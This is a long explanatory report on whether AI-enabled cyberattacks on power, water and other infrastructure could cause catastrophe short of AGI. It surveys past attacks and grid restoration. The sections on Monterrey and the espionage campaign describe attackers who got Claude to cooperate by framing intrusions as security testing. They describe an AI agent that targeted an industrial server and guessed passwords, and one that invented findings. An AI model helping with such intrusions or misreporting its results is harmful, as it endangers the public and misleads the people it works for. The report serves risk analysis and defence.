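# AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a route to catastrophe without AGI

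## What would count as an infrastructure catastrophe caused by AI short of AGI?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers lives or the economy, such as power, water, payments, hospitals and telecoms. Computers run much of it, so someone who gains control of the right computers can in principle stop the service. In an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure, an AI system does some or all of the attacker's work. Many writers on the dangers of AI have assumed that a catastrophe would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as skilled people at all kinds of tasks. Others offer infrastructure as a counterexample, because breaking into computers seems to be a narrow skill and the damage could be widespread. Whether the counterexample works depends partly on engineering and partly on how much damage counts as a catastrophe.

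### The computers that run a water plant

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts 16 sectors as critical, from dams and chemicals to food and financial services. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) stress how much these sectors depend on one another in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their example, a power company loses the communications network it uses to monitor and control its lines. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance sets off a cascading blackout, a power failure that spreads as each failed part overloads others. The blackout then stops refineries, pipelines and water treatment plants that were otherwise working normally.

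Security engineers distinguish information technology (IT) from operational technology (OT). IT consists of ordinary office computers, servers and networks, while OT consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. At a water treatment plant, IT handles email and customers' bills, and OT controls the equipment that moves and treats the water.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the OT work. They are small industrial computers that directly operate equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. According to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), PLCs in water plants switch pumps on and off to fill tanks, pace the flow of chemicals, gather data for regulators and raise alarms. PLCs operate equipment through control loops. For example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and the PLC compares the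 reading with a target that an engineer has set, starts a pump if the level is too low, and checks the next reading. Loops repeat every few minutes or every few milliseconds, and operators follow them on screens from which they can also change the targets. Some hazardous processes, especially in chemical plants and refineries, also have a separate safety system that brings the equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit.

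A technician can restart a misbehaving office server, but restarting OT can interrupt a process that must not stop. Plant owners therefore plan outages days or weeks ahead and test every software update before installing it. Stouffer and colleagues put the usual life of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for IT equipment. Flaws therefore stay unfixed for a long time, and many older devices lack encryption or even password protection. Companies have also connected their plants to office networks and the internet for remote access, which removes much of the isolation that used to protect them. These weaknesses help attackers, but control equipment varies from site to site, which makes attacks harder. Its protocols may be proprietary, and two identical PLCs in different plants may do quite different jobs.

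CISA issued its 2023 notice because attackers had got into a programmable logic controller at a US water facility. The local water authority took the system offline and ran the plant by hand, and CISA knew of no risk to the drinking water. So an attacker can reach a plant's controls without making the town's water unsafe.

### The attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of steps from first access to final effect, all of which must succeed. An attack on physical infrastructure has five steps. First, the attacker gains access to a machine, often on the IT side. Second, the attacker moves through the network, gathering permissions and information. Third, the attacker crosses into OT to reach the controls. Fourth, the attacker causes an effect, such as stopping a pump or opening a breaker. Fifth, the attacker keeps the effect going while the operators try to repair it. An attack on a service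 that consists of IT, such as payments, skips the third step.

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack into two stages. In the first, which is close to ordinary espionage, the attacker gets in, stays in and learns how the plant works. In the second, the attacker develops an attack for one particular installation and tests it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy, before using it. This second stage is needed because control systems are designed around the process they run, and nobody can produce a predictable physical result in a plant they do not understand. Assante and Lee rate simply knocking out the controls as significantly easier than manipulating the process by design or keeping the ability to attack again, which a long outage would depend on.

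In 2022 CISA and the US National Security Agency published a similar sequence that starts one step earlier, when the attacker chooses an effect and a target that suits it. The agencies also said that attackers can carry out the steps at the same time and repeat them, according to the trade outlet Industrial Cyber.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success, which would seem to help most those attackers that are cheap to run and never tire. If, for illustration, an attacker has an even chance at each of the five steps and the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%. With three independent tries at each step, the chance per step rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance for the whole chain rises to about 51%. In practice, every try also gives the defenders a chance to notice something, and the tries are not really independent.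 An attacker that does not understand how a substation works will fail at the same point on the third attempt as on the first. An attacker can therefore have a high average score across the steps and still have no chance of finishing, because it fails at one of them every time.

### AI agents and harnesses

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Its core is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, which by itself only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as the language model plus a harness. The harness is software that writes the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of what has happened so far and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering it.

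"Harness" does not yet have a settled definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds several in use, some of which reserve "scaffold" for the parts that developers put together in advance. Here "harness" means everything around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both made for writing software, are familiar examples.

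Any test of an agent's abilities measures the model and its harness together, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. The harness also complicates the distinction between narrow and general systems. It can supply specialised tools or divide the work among several models, so no single model needs to be capable of every step in an attack chain.

### What "AGI" means here

AGI here means an AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and rejects his definition because a standard tied to humans and to cognitive tasks only is not really general.

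*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. This standard is awkward for questions about infrastructure because most well-educated adults could not run a power station, let alone sabotage one in a planned way. An AI might therefore meet the standard and still lack the skills the attack chain requires. A standard based on skilled people is more demanding.

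*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current AI systems already are AGI against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The family based on task performance supported the claim, and three others did not. The fifth, based on economic effect, gave no answer without data on how far AI replaces labour. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models will not make the definitions agree.

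How AGI is defined can settle in advance whether AI could cause a catastrophe without it. Under a loose enough definition, today's models are already AGI, so no catastrophe they caused could count as one without AGI. Under a very strict definition, almost no machine is AGI, so almost any catastrophe caused by AI would count. The definition used here is meant to leave the question open.

### Three levels of harm

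The lowest level is about $10 billion in damage. Cyberattacks have already done roughly this much harm without AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites more than $14 billion in damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms (programs that spread from computer to computer on their own).

An event that costs about $100 billion is a national disaster. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, equates that sum with a blackout that lasts about a week and affects around 100 million people.

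A more severe level of damage threatens a society's survival. The country can no longer supply its people with food and water or keep order, for long enough that it may not recover. Money is no longer a useful measure of damage this severe. It is still less than an existential risk, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) defines, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. One country could collapse without destroying that potential. Ord's term "risk factor" fits better because it covers events, such as a war between great powers, that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves.

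Which of these counts as a catastrophe is partly subjective. Dubber and Lazar use the jurist Richard Posner's definition, which covers enormous losses, often with a large non-monetary component. Posner placed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of his scale, and the worms of 2017 fall far short of that, regardless of their financial cost. Dollar figures are convenient for comparing attacks but can mislead, because an attack on hospitals might kill a great many people and cost comparatively little.

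### The argument to be tested

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that many proposed scenarios of AI catastrophe assume AI of at least human level. But according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), AIs need only a few specific capabilities, such as hacking, to cause a catastrophe, "even if they couldn't iron a shirt". Dubber and Lazar expect states to build autonomous agents for attacking electricity, fuel and water infrastructure. They fear that such an agent, once out of control, could copy itself across the world's networks faster than anyone could remove it. They think this problem will almost certainly arrive long before superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

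Put as an argument, the counterexample has three premises:

1. **Sufficient harm.** An attack on infrastructure could do damage at a given level.
2. **Sufficient capability.** An AI agent could carry out such an attack, or supply something without which it would fail.
3. **No need for generality.** An agent could have that capability without being AGI.

If all three premises hold for the same level of harm, a catastrophe at that level does not require AGI. An argument that uses a nationwide blackout to show the harm and a break-in at one company to show the capability does not establish this conclusion. The premises also become harder to satisfy together as the harm grows. Greater harm generally means more targets, more kinds of equipment and a longer fight against repair crews. Each of these adds to the skills an agent needs, which makes it harder to call that agent narrow. GovAI, for example,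 identifies the main obstacle to a $100 billion grid attack as coordinating diverse capabilities across many targets, which seems to require management skills more than hacking skills.

Dubber and Lazar do not close this gap, because their contrast is with superintelligence, and an agent could fall well short of that and still be AGI. They also grant that autonomous decision-making in the final stage of an attack is the weakest link, and that a reliable "operations module", which would plan and direct all the other components, was only a possibility when they wrote. If generality is needed anywhere, it is probably there. They answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle by arguing that network traffic follows explicit rules and is far easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that the 2017 worms spread worldwide without any ability to adapt. This is a good reply for spreading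 through IT, but a weaker one for OT, where the difficulty, if Assante and Lee are right, is understanding the plant.

"Caused by AI" can also mean different things. Dubber and Lazar have a fully autonomous agent in mind. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, described a more modest role for AI in Axios' *The Big One* in February 2026, saying that it scales up weaknesses that already exist in software and brittle systems. In that role, AI may only give human attackers better tools, and the relevant measure is uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what a given attacker could do without it. Because human attackers can supply the planning and judgement themselves, the premise about generality becomes much easier to accept, but the AI's share in the result shrinks. If the same people could have done the same damage anyway, AI did not cause the catastrophe, so the counterexample needs cases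 in which they would have failed without it.

People who expect harm from AI short of superintelligence disagree about how much it will cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey conducted in repeated rounds) of 272 experts. One anonymous participant expected that by 2030 models would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. The participant thought this would be enough for misaligned agents, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, to mount catastrophic attacks on infrastructure. Another expected a growing number of narrow systems to cause many smaller harms. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would probably hit a few chosen targets or a single industry, because nobody would use their best weapons on everything at once.

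## What have attacks on infrastructure done so far, and what part has AI played?

Over about twenty years of tampering with industrial systems, attackers have caused blackouts, halted a fuel pipeline and wrecked machinery, nearly always without any sign of AI. These cases show how much harm successful attacks do, so they bear on the premise of sufficient harm. Since late 2025 some attackers have used AI, and investigators have recovered enough evidence to say what it did for them.

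### Sabotage and blackouts before AI

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of software destroying machinery. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It did not disrupt any public services. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which had the resources to study how the centrifuges would fail.

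The core parts of an even older sabotage program, fast16, date from 2005, according to *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, Help Net Security's account of recent attacks on industry. The program falsified the results of engineering simulations and did not touch machinery. It did this only under conditions that arise when someone simulates a nuclear weapon, so its makers must have understood weapon design.

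The first publicly acknowledged blackouts caused by a cyberattack occurred in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, intruders struck three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes of each other, and several people opened the breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. The number of people affected was probably larger, because one customer is often a whole household. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

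The attackers disconnected 30 substations at one of the companies for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which Assante and Lee wrote with a colleague for a security training institute and the North American electricity industry. The attackers also erased computers, damaged communication devices at substations beyond repair and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage. Staff restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, but two months later all three companies were still running with reduced control. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, but were impressed by the patience of the attackers, who may have spent six months or more studying the networks. The attackers caused the blackout by operating the companies' own control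 software, and the malware that investigators found could not have caused it by itself.

A year later attackers automated that last step, using malware called Industroyer to open every circuit breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for a little over an hour, less time than in the earlier blackout carried out by hand. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database kept by NATO's cyber defence centre, puts the loss at one-fifth of the city's consumption at the time.

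It is unclear why anyone would build such an elaborate tool for a one-hour blackout. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, at first thought the attack might have been a trial run, because the malware had abilities that the attackers never fully used. The Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* describes how Dragos later re-examined the code and came to think that the attackers had wanted to damage equipment, and that the short blackout was the result of a failed plan.

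In May 2021, a criminal group encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attackers did not need to touch the pipeline's controls, because the company shut it down for five days as a precaution. Panic buying followed, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and no equipment was damaged. Ordinary IT skills were enough to cause the shutdown, so an attacker does not always need to understand how a plant works in order to stop it. But an owner who has shut down a working pipeline can also restart it, which limits how long this kind of outage is likely to last.

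### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyberattack response teams, likens the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled controllers that connect the sites to the grid company, so the company could no longer supervise them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and the Polish grid would have remained stable even if they had all stopped. At the heating plant, the attackers had been stealing information on and off for months, but security software blocked their file-destroying program.

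A smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, came closer to a real loss. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the equipment that treats water for the plant's own use. They had spent a week exploring the network and were active in it for nearly five hours on the day of the attack. To prolong the disruption, the fifth step of the attack chain, they locked controllers with new passwords and made other devices unreachable. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still inside, by resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity.

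The plant's owner at first assumed that a contractor doing maintenance that day had caused the failure by mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of the other attacks, and it then needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had got in. It disclosed the incident in August 2026, over seven months after it happened. Other plants may well have blamed similar failures on contractors without investigating further, so the public record of attacks on industrial equipment is probably incomplete.

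CERT Polska found that the network of hacked machines used in the attack largely matched one used by a group that security firms call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

### Water systems and power plants in 2026

Attacks on industrial controllers became much more frequent in 2026, during the US war with Iran. Help Net Security reports that CISA and other US agencies have tracked a group, which they believe is linked to Iran, in government facilities, water systems and energy sites since at least March. The group copied project files from controllers and altered the data on operators' screens. False readings can be dangerous in themselves, because an operator who trusts them may respond in a way that causes damage.

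In late July, Minnesota officials announced an attack on more than 30 of the state's water systems but had not asked residents to change their drinking habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). A few days later, Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, and Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water* (2026) said all nine were operating safely. But by late August, hackers had affected water pressure in some towns, where officials had told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) in Axios. Nobody has reported any illness as a result.

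Sabin also relays a report in The Telegraph that hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant, prompting a four-day shutdown. Important details are missing, including what kind of plant it was and which devices the hackers reached. An expert at the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. If the report is accurate, the shutdown lasted far longer than either Ukrainian blackout but did not affect the country's wider power supply. A grid has spare capacity so that it can lose a plant without cutting off customers, so an attacker would have to disable much more than one site to cause a large blackout.

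Most hostile activity never gets as far as these cases did. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, sent to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Help Net Security reports that every attempt to change something on a device came from a single machine.

### Wrecked compressors and a broken weapon

In 2026, an intruder took over the refrigeration controls at an Israeli food producer and locked the operators out of the central controller. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, because the replacement compressors did not match the originals and everything around them had to change too. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, blames a group called Cyber Isnaad Front, which it considers a front for the Iranian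 state.

The damage was local, and there are no reports of anyone outside the company losing a service. The attack is still one of very few publicly known cyberattacks that physically destroyed working machinery rather than the electronics that control it. It required little skill with computers. Help Net Security argues that the rare skill it did require was refrigeration engineering, since the intruder had to know which settings would send liquid into a compressor and that this would destroy it.

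ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, did nothing. The security firm Darktrace found a mistake in the code that checks whether the malware has reached an intended target, which makes the check fail and the malware delete itself. Darktrace thinks a working version could have done real damage by raising chlorine levels and water pressure. That seems to overstate how close the malware was to working, because according to Help Net Security, the part that was supposed to do this only adds some text to a settings file, and the support for industrial protocols is unfinished. The only component that works spreads the malware on USB drives, so its makers could write ordinary malware but had not managed the part that deals with a water plant.

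The security company Kaspersky included both cases in its review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached machinery. The rest were the usual theft, extortion and spying in office networks.

### The Monterrey water utility

The clearest evidence of how AI helps people attack infrastructure comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to help break into several Mexican government bodies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* counts nine agencies and about 195 million stolen identity and tax records. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and a water utility. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s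 Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026), the utility supplies the Monterrey metropolitan area, which has about five million people.

Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, had recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine those related to the utility. Dragos studied more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that the AI had written. Its findings, published in May 2026, are unusually detailed because they draw on these materials as well as on traces in the victim's network.

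The attacker was already inside the utility's office network in January when they gave Claude the broad task of gathering intelligence across it. They did not mention industrial equipment, and Dragos saw no sign that they knew much about it. While listing the machines it could find, Claude came across a server that passes data between the utility's office and industrial systems. It identified the server's purpose, judged that it might lead to the systems that run the water supply, and marked it as a valuable target. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran an automated attempt to log in with them.

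None of the passwords worked. SecurityWeek reports that Claude made two rounds of attempts before the attacker gave up on the server and went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see into the industrial network. The attempt failed at the third step of the attack chain, the crossing from IT into OT, because the password was too hard to guess.

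The accounts differ on how much of this Claude did on its own initiative. Dragos credits it with finding the server, assessing it and starting to develop a way in, all without any prompt about industrial systems. Help Net Security writes that the attacker told Claude to attack the server after learning what it was. Dragos's public account does not make clear who decided to attack. Even what Claude did unprompted was a reasonable reading of its instructions, since anyone asked to survey a network for an intruder would be expected to point out its most valuable machines. Nobody had told Claude to look for a water plant, but that does not mean it had formed an aim of its own.

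AI also made the rest of the break-in much faster. Claude wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program, and kept revising it as parts failed. It took the software for controlling hacked machines from a basic version to a professional one within two days. OpenAI's models sorted the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Dragos estimates that work that usually takes days or weeks took hours. It also stresses that the techniques were all publicly known, that the models contributed nothing new against industrial equipment, and that it had not seen AI agents attacking infrastructure autonomously. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice that companies need more monitoring deserves some caution. Its modest account of what the AI achieved is more credible, because exaggerating the threat could help its sales.

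Dragos argues that the failed login is worrying because far more criminals can break into office networks than know anything about industrial plants, and AI can now direct those criminals towards the plants. WaterISAC, the US water sector's body for sharing security information, makes a similar point in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, which tells utilities that they have less time between a break-in and an attempt on their equipment. Help Net Security goes further and suggests that a model which can recognise an industrial server supplies the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. But recognising that a server matters, as Claude did, is different from knowing how to damage equipment, as the intruder at the food plant knew what would break a compressor. The Monterrey case doesn't test whether Claude could have worked out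 something comparable for a water system.

### Espionage by AI agent

In November 2025, two months before the Monterrey break-in, Anthropic described a campaign in which AI did an even larger share of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that a group Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

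The operators built software that split each operation into small technical tasks for Claude, and they got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to exploiting it. Claude sometimes made up findings, such as passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Outsiders could not check much of Anthropic's account because the company did not publish the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack.

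The campaign aimed to steal information, and Anthropic reported no disruption of any service. It therefore provides evidence only about the first two of the five steps in the attack chain, getting in and moving around. For those steps it is stronger evidence than the Monterrey attack, because the agent worked for long stretches without a person steering it, against several victims, for a client with demanding standards. But that client could presumably have broken into these organisations without AI, so AI mostly saved it labour, whereas AI also gave the Monterrey attacker an understanding they lacked.

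### AI-written code against industrial controllers

By August 2026 the US government was warning of AI-written tools made specifically for industrial equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint notice from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, says that unidentified attackers were searching the internet for poorly protected controllers in US factories, power and water systems, chemical plants and food production. It says they were using AI to write scripts that exploit known flaws in these controllers, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. According to the notice, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools.

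The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation, in which the attackers tested their methods on particular models of controller and learned about sites they might later disrupt. The notice lists damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences but reports none. It also doesn't connect the AI-written scripts to the attacks in Minnesota and Michigan. Sabin notes that the same type of controller played a key role in the attacks on water systems, which makes a connection plausible but doesn't establish one.

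The August notice was the latest of several. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that in April attackers had exploited another manufacturer's controllers in water and energy systems. Shortly before the Minnesota attack, CISA extended its warning to three manufacturers. The new element in August was the use of AI. According to Sabin's sources, attackers used to need a copy of the device, or long study of its manuals, before they could do much with it. A model trained on the manuals shortens that stage, but it helps less with working out what a particular plant uses the controller for, because the manuals don't cover that.

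AI-written code has turned up in other attacks on industry, and some of it is poor. In the Polish attack, the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company contained a section that a language model had probably written. CERT Polska concluded this partly from nonsensical comments in the code that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The section overwrites only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but does so inefficiently enough that overwriting the whole file would have been quicker. The attackers mounted a coordinated attack on dozens of sites, so it is very unlikely that AI made the attack possible. Kaspersky's review for the second quarter of 2026 includes three more groups whose malware showed signs of AI assistance, one of which was attacking Russian defence companies.

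### How much AI has added so far

No cyberattack has caused close to $100 billion in damage. The worms of 2017, the costliest on record, caused about $14 billion, mainly by disabling ordinary computers. Attacks on physical infrastructure have done much less damage. Intruders often get into industrial networks and occasionally interrupt a service, but they have destroyed heavy machinery only a few times in two decades. When a service failed, operators usually restored it within hours or days by switching to manual control or using saved copies of their software.

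Past attacks are an imperfect guide to the worst that could happen, because they reflect what attackers have chosen to do as well as what they can do. A government that has gained access to a rival's power grid has good reasons to save that access for a war. But the attacks of 2026 took place during a war, and their worst reported effects are a shut power plant, a ruined refrigeration system and some towns having to boil their water. This is modest evidence that the attackers were limited by ability as well as by restraint.

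So far AI has made known methods faster and opened them to less skilled people. No publicly known attack that relied on AI has damaged industrial machinery or cut off a service. However, investigators can recognise AI's part only under favourable conditions. Gambit recovered the Monterrey attacker's files, Anthropic could observe its own customers, and the poor quality of the Polish code made AI's part recognisable. An attacker who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own computers and tidies up the code would leave none of these clues. AI's share in the attacks of 2026 may therefore be larger than anyone can show, especially for the groups that were attacking water systems in the same summer that AI-written tools for controllers appeared.

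The Monterrey attack comes closest to one that needed AI, because the attacker would probably have overlooked the industrial server without it. Even with AI, the attacker could not get past a login page.

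## What would it take to black out a country for a week?

Most other infrastructure eventually stops working without electricity, so analysts studying what a catastrophic attack would involve usually start with the power grid. Their estimates depend on how far a blackout can spread and how long engineers need to restore power.

### Keeping supply and demand equal

A grid can store very little of the electricity that flows through it, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Operators forecast demand minutes, hours and days ahead. The longer forecasts let them schedule reserves (power stations or batteries that can add power at short notice) before a spike in demand forces them to cut customers off in turn, according to *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

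The quickest sign of an imbalance is a change in the grid's frequency. Alternating current runs through 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and the large generators on a grid all spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The inertia of these heavy machines slows the fall and gives automatic controls a few seconds to raise output elsewhere. If the frequency still drops by more than a percent or two, automatic switches disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid, which engineers call load shedding.

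Heavy spinning turbines give a power grid inertia, which helps it withstand a sudden loss of generation. Cyber Daily, an Australian trade outlet, argues that this is why Poland came through the attack of December 2025 so well. Coal and lignite plants with such turbines supply more than half of Polish power, and the outlet suggests that a country more reliant on solar panels, which have no moving parts, might have suffered a widespread blackout. But the attack is poor evidence for the value of inertia, because the wind and solar farms kept generating throughout and the coal plants had no lost output to replace.

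### How failures spread

Every important line, transformer and generator has a protective relay, a device that measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the reading becomes dangerous. This protects equipment that can take years to replace, but it also disconnects that equipment from the grid. When a line is disconnected, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, and if that overloads one of them, its relay disconnects it too. To prevent this, operators run the grid so that it can lose any single component without overloading another.

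A cascade therefore usually needs several things to go wrong at once. *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids* (Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues) traces cascades to combinations of statistically rare events. The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario is an example. The alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room had failed without the operators noticing. Three high-voltage lines then sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed, and nobody reduced the load on the remaining lines. When another important line disconnected shortly after four in the afternoon, the failure spread from Ohio to New York and Ontario within about seven minutes. More than 500 generating units shut down, and about 50 million people lost power.

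The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in about half a minute on 28 April 2025. The voltage rose too high and power plants disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher still. Nearly 60 million people lost power. Investigators found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the collapse.

An attacker could deliberately cause the combination of failures that occurred by coincidence in Ohio, so the rarity of natural cascades is weak evidence of how often attacks might cause them. But the attacker would have to arrange all of those failures on a grid whose state changes from hour to hour.

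### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from outside to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total collapse, engineers restore the grid through a procedure called a black start. They begin with the few plants that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams and gas turbines with diesel engines or batteries. They use the first plant to power a line to a second one, and they reconnect customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay equal at each step. If they add too large a block, the frequency can fall far enough to black out everything they have rebuilt. They usually build several small live grids this way and join them once their frequencies match.

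A country can restore power much faster if a neighbour's grid still works. Spanish engineers drew power from France and Morocco as well as from their own dams, and had restored nearly all supply about 16 hours after the collapse. After the 2003 blackout, many customers had power again within a day, although some American areas waited four days.

Britain has never had to restart its whole grid. According to the press article *How a blackout could put Britain four meals away from anarchy*, the Cabinet Office has estimated that restoring electricity to the entire country would take at least five days. Spain's experience suggests that it could be faster, but Britain can draw power from its neighbours only through undersea cables.

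Engineers can also plan for a collapse by deciding in advance where to split the grid. *Weathering the Storm* (2026), from Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works for the US government, proposes dividing the American grid into "islands" in an emergency so that a failure in one cannot spread to the next. The simplest islands would be the areas where one operator already balances supply and demand. An island with too few power stations would have to disconnect some customers, but the rest would keep their power.

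Ordinary outages are much shorter than a week. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* finds that the average major outage in the United States lasted 11.8 hours in 2024, up from 9.6 hours in 2018. An outage counts as major if at least 30,000 customers, or 15% of a county's customers if that is fewer, lose power. To keep a large region dark for a week, an attacker has to stop power from being restored as well as cause the initial outage.

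### One hundred million people for a week

In a July 2026 study for GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe works out what blackout would cause $100 billion of economic damage in the United States. He estimates that around 100 million people, nearly a third of the population, would have to lose power for roughly a week. The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, and those of Texas and the West each serve fewer than 100 million people, so a single cascade could reach this size only in the East.

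Blackouts of different sizes can be compared in person-days, each of which is one person without electricity for one day. A blackout that affects 100 million people for seven days amounts to 700 million person-days, and $100 billion divided by that is about $143 per person-day.

The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most about 56,000 customer-days. The blackout in van der Merwe's scenario is about 12,000 times larger, which is consistent with his own statement that it would be four orders of magnitude larger than any cyberattack on a grid so far. If each customer is counted as two or three people, the factor is nearer 5,000.

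At the same rate, $10 billion of damage requires 70 million person-days without power. A week-long blackout in a country of ten million people, such as Portugal or Sweden, would be enough.

| Blackout | People affected | Time without power | Person-days | Cost at $143 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | 56,000 (customer-days) | $8 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | nearly 60 million | about half a day | 30 million | $4 billion |
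| North America, 2003 | 50 million | about a day | 50 million | $7 billion |
| A $10 billion attack | 10 million | a week | 70 million | $10 billion |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | a week | 700 million | $100 billion |

The times for 2003 and 2025 are rough averages, since some customers got their power back within hours and others waited much longer.

### Is $143 a sensible price?

The joint US-Canadian government investigation of the 2003 blackout cited estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. About 40 million of the people affected lived there. If they went without power for a day on average, the cost was $100 to $250 per person per day. Prices have since risen by more than two-thirds, so $143 per person per day is somewhat low in today's money.

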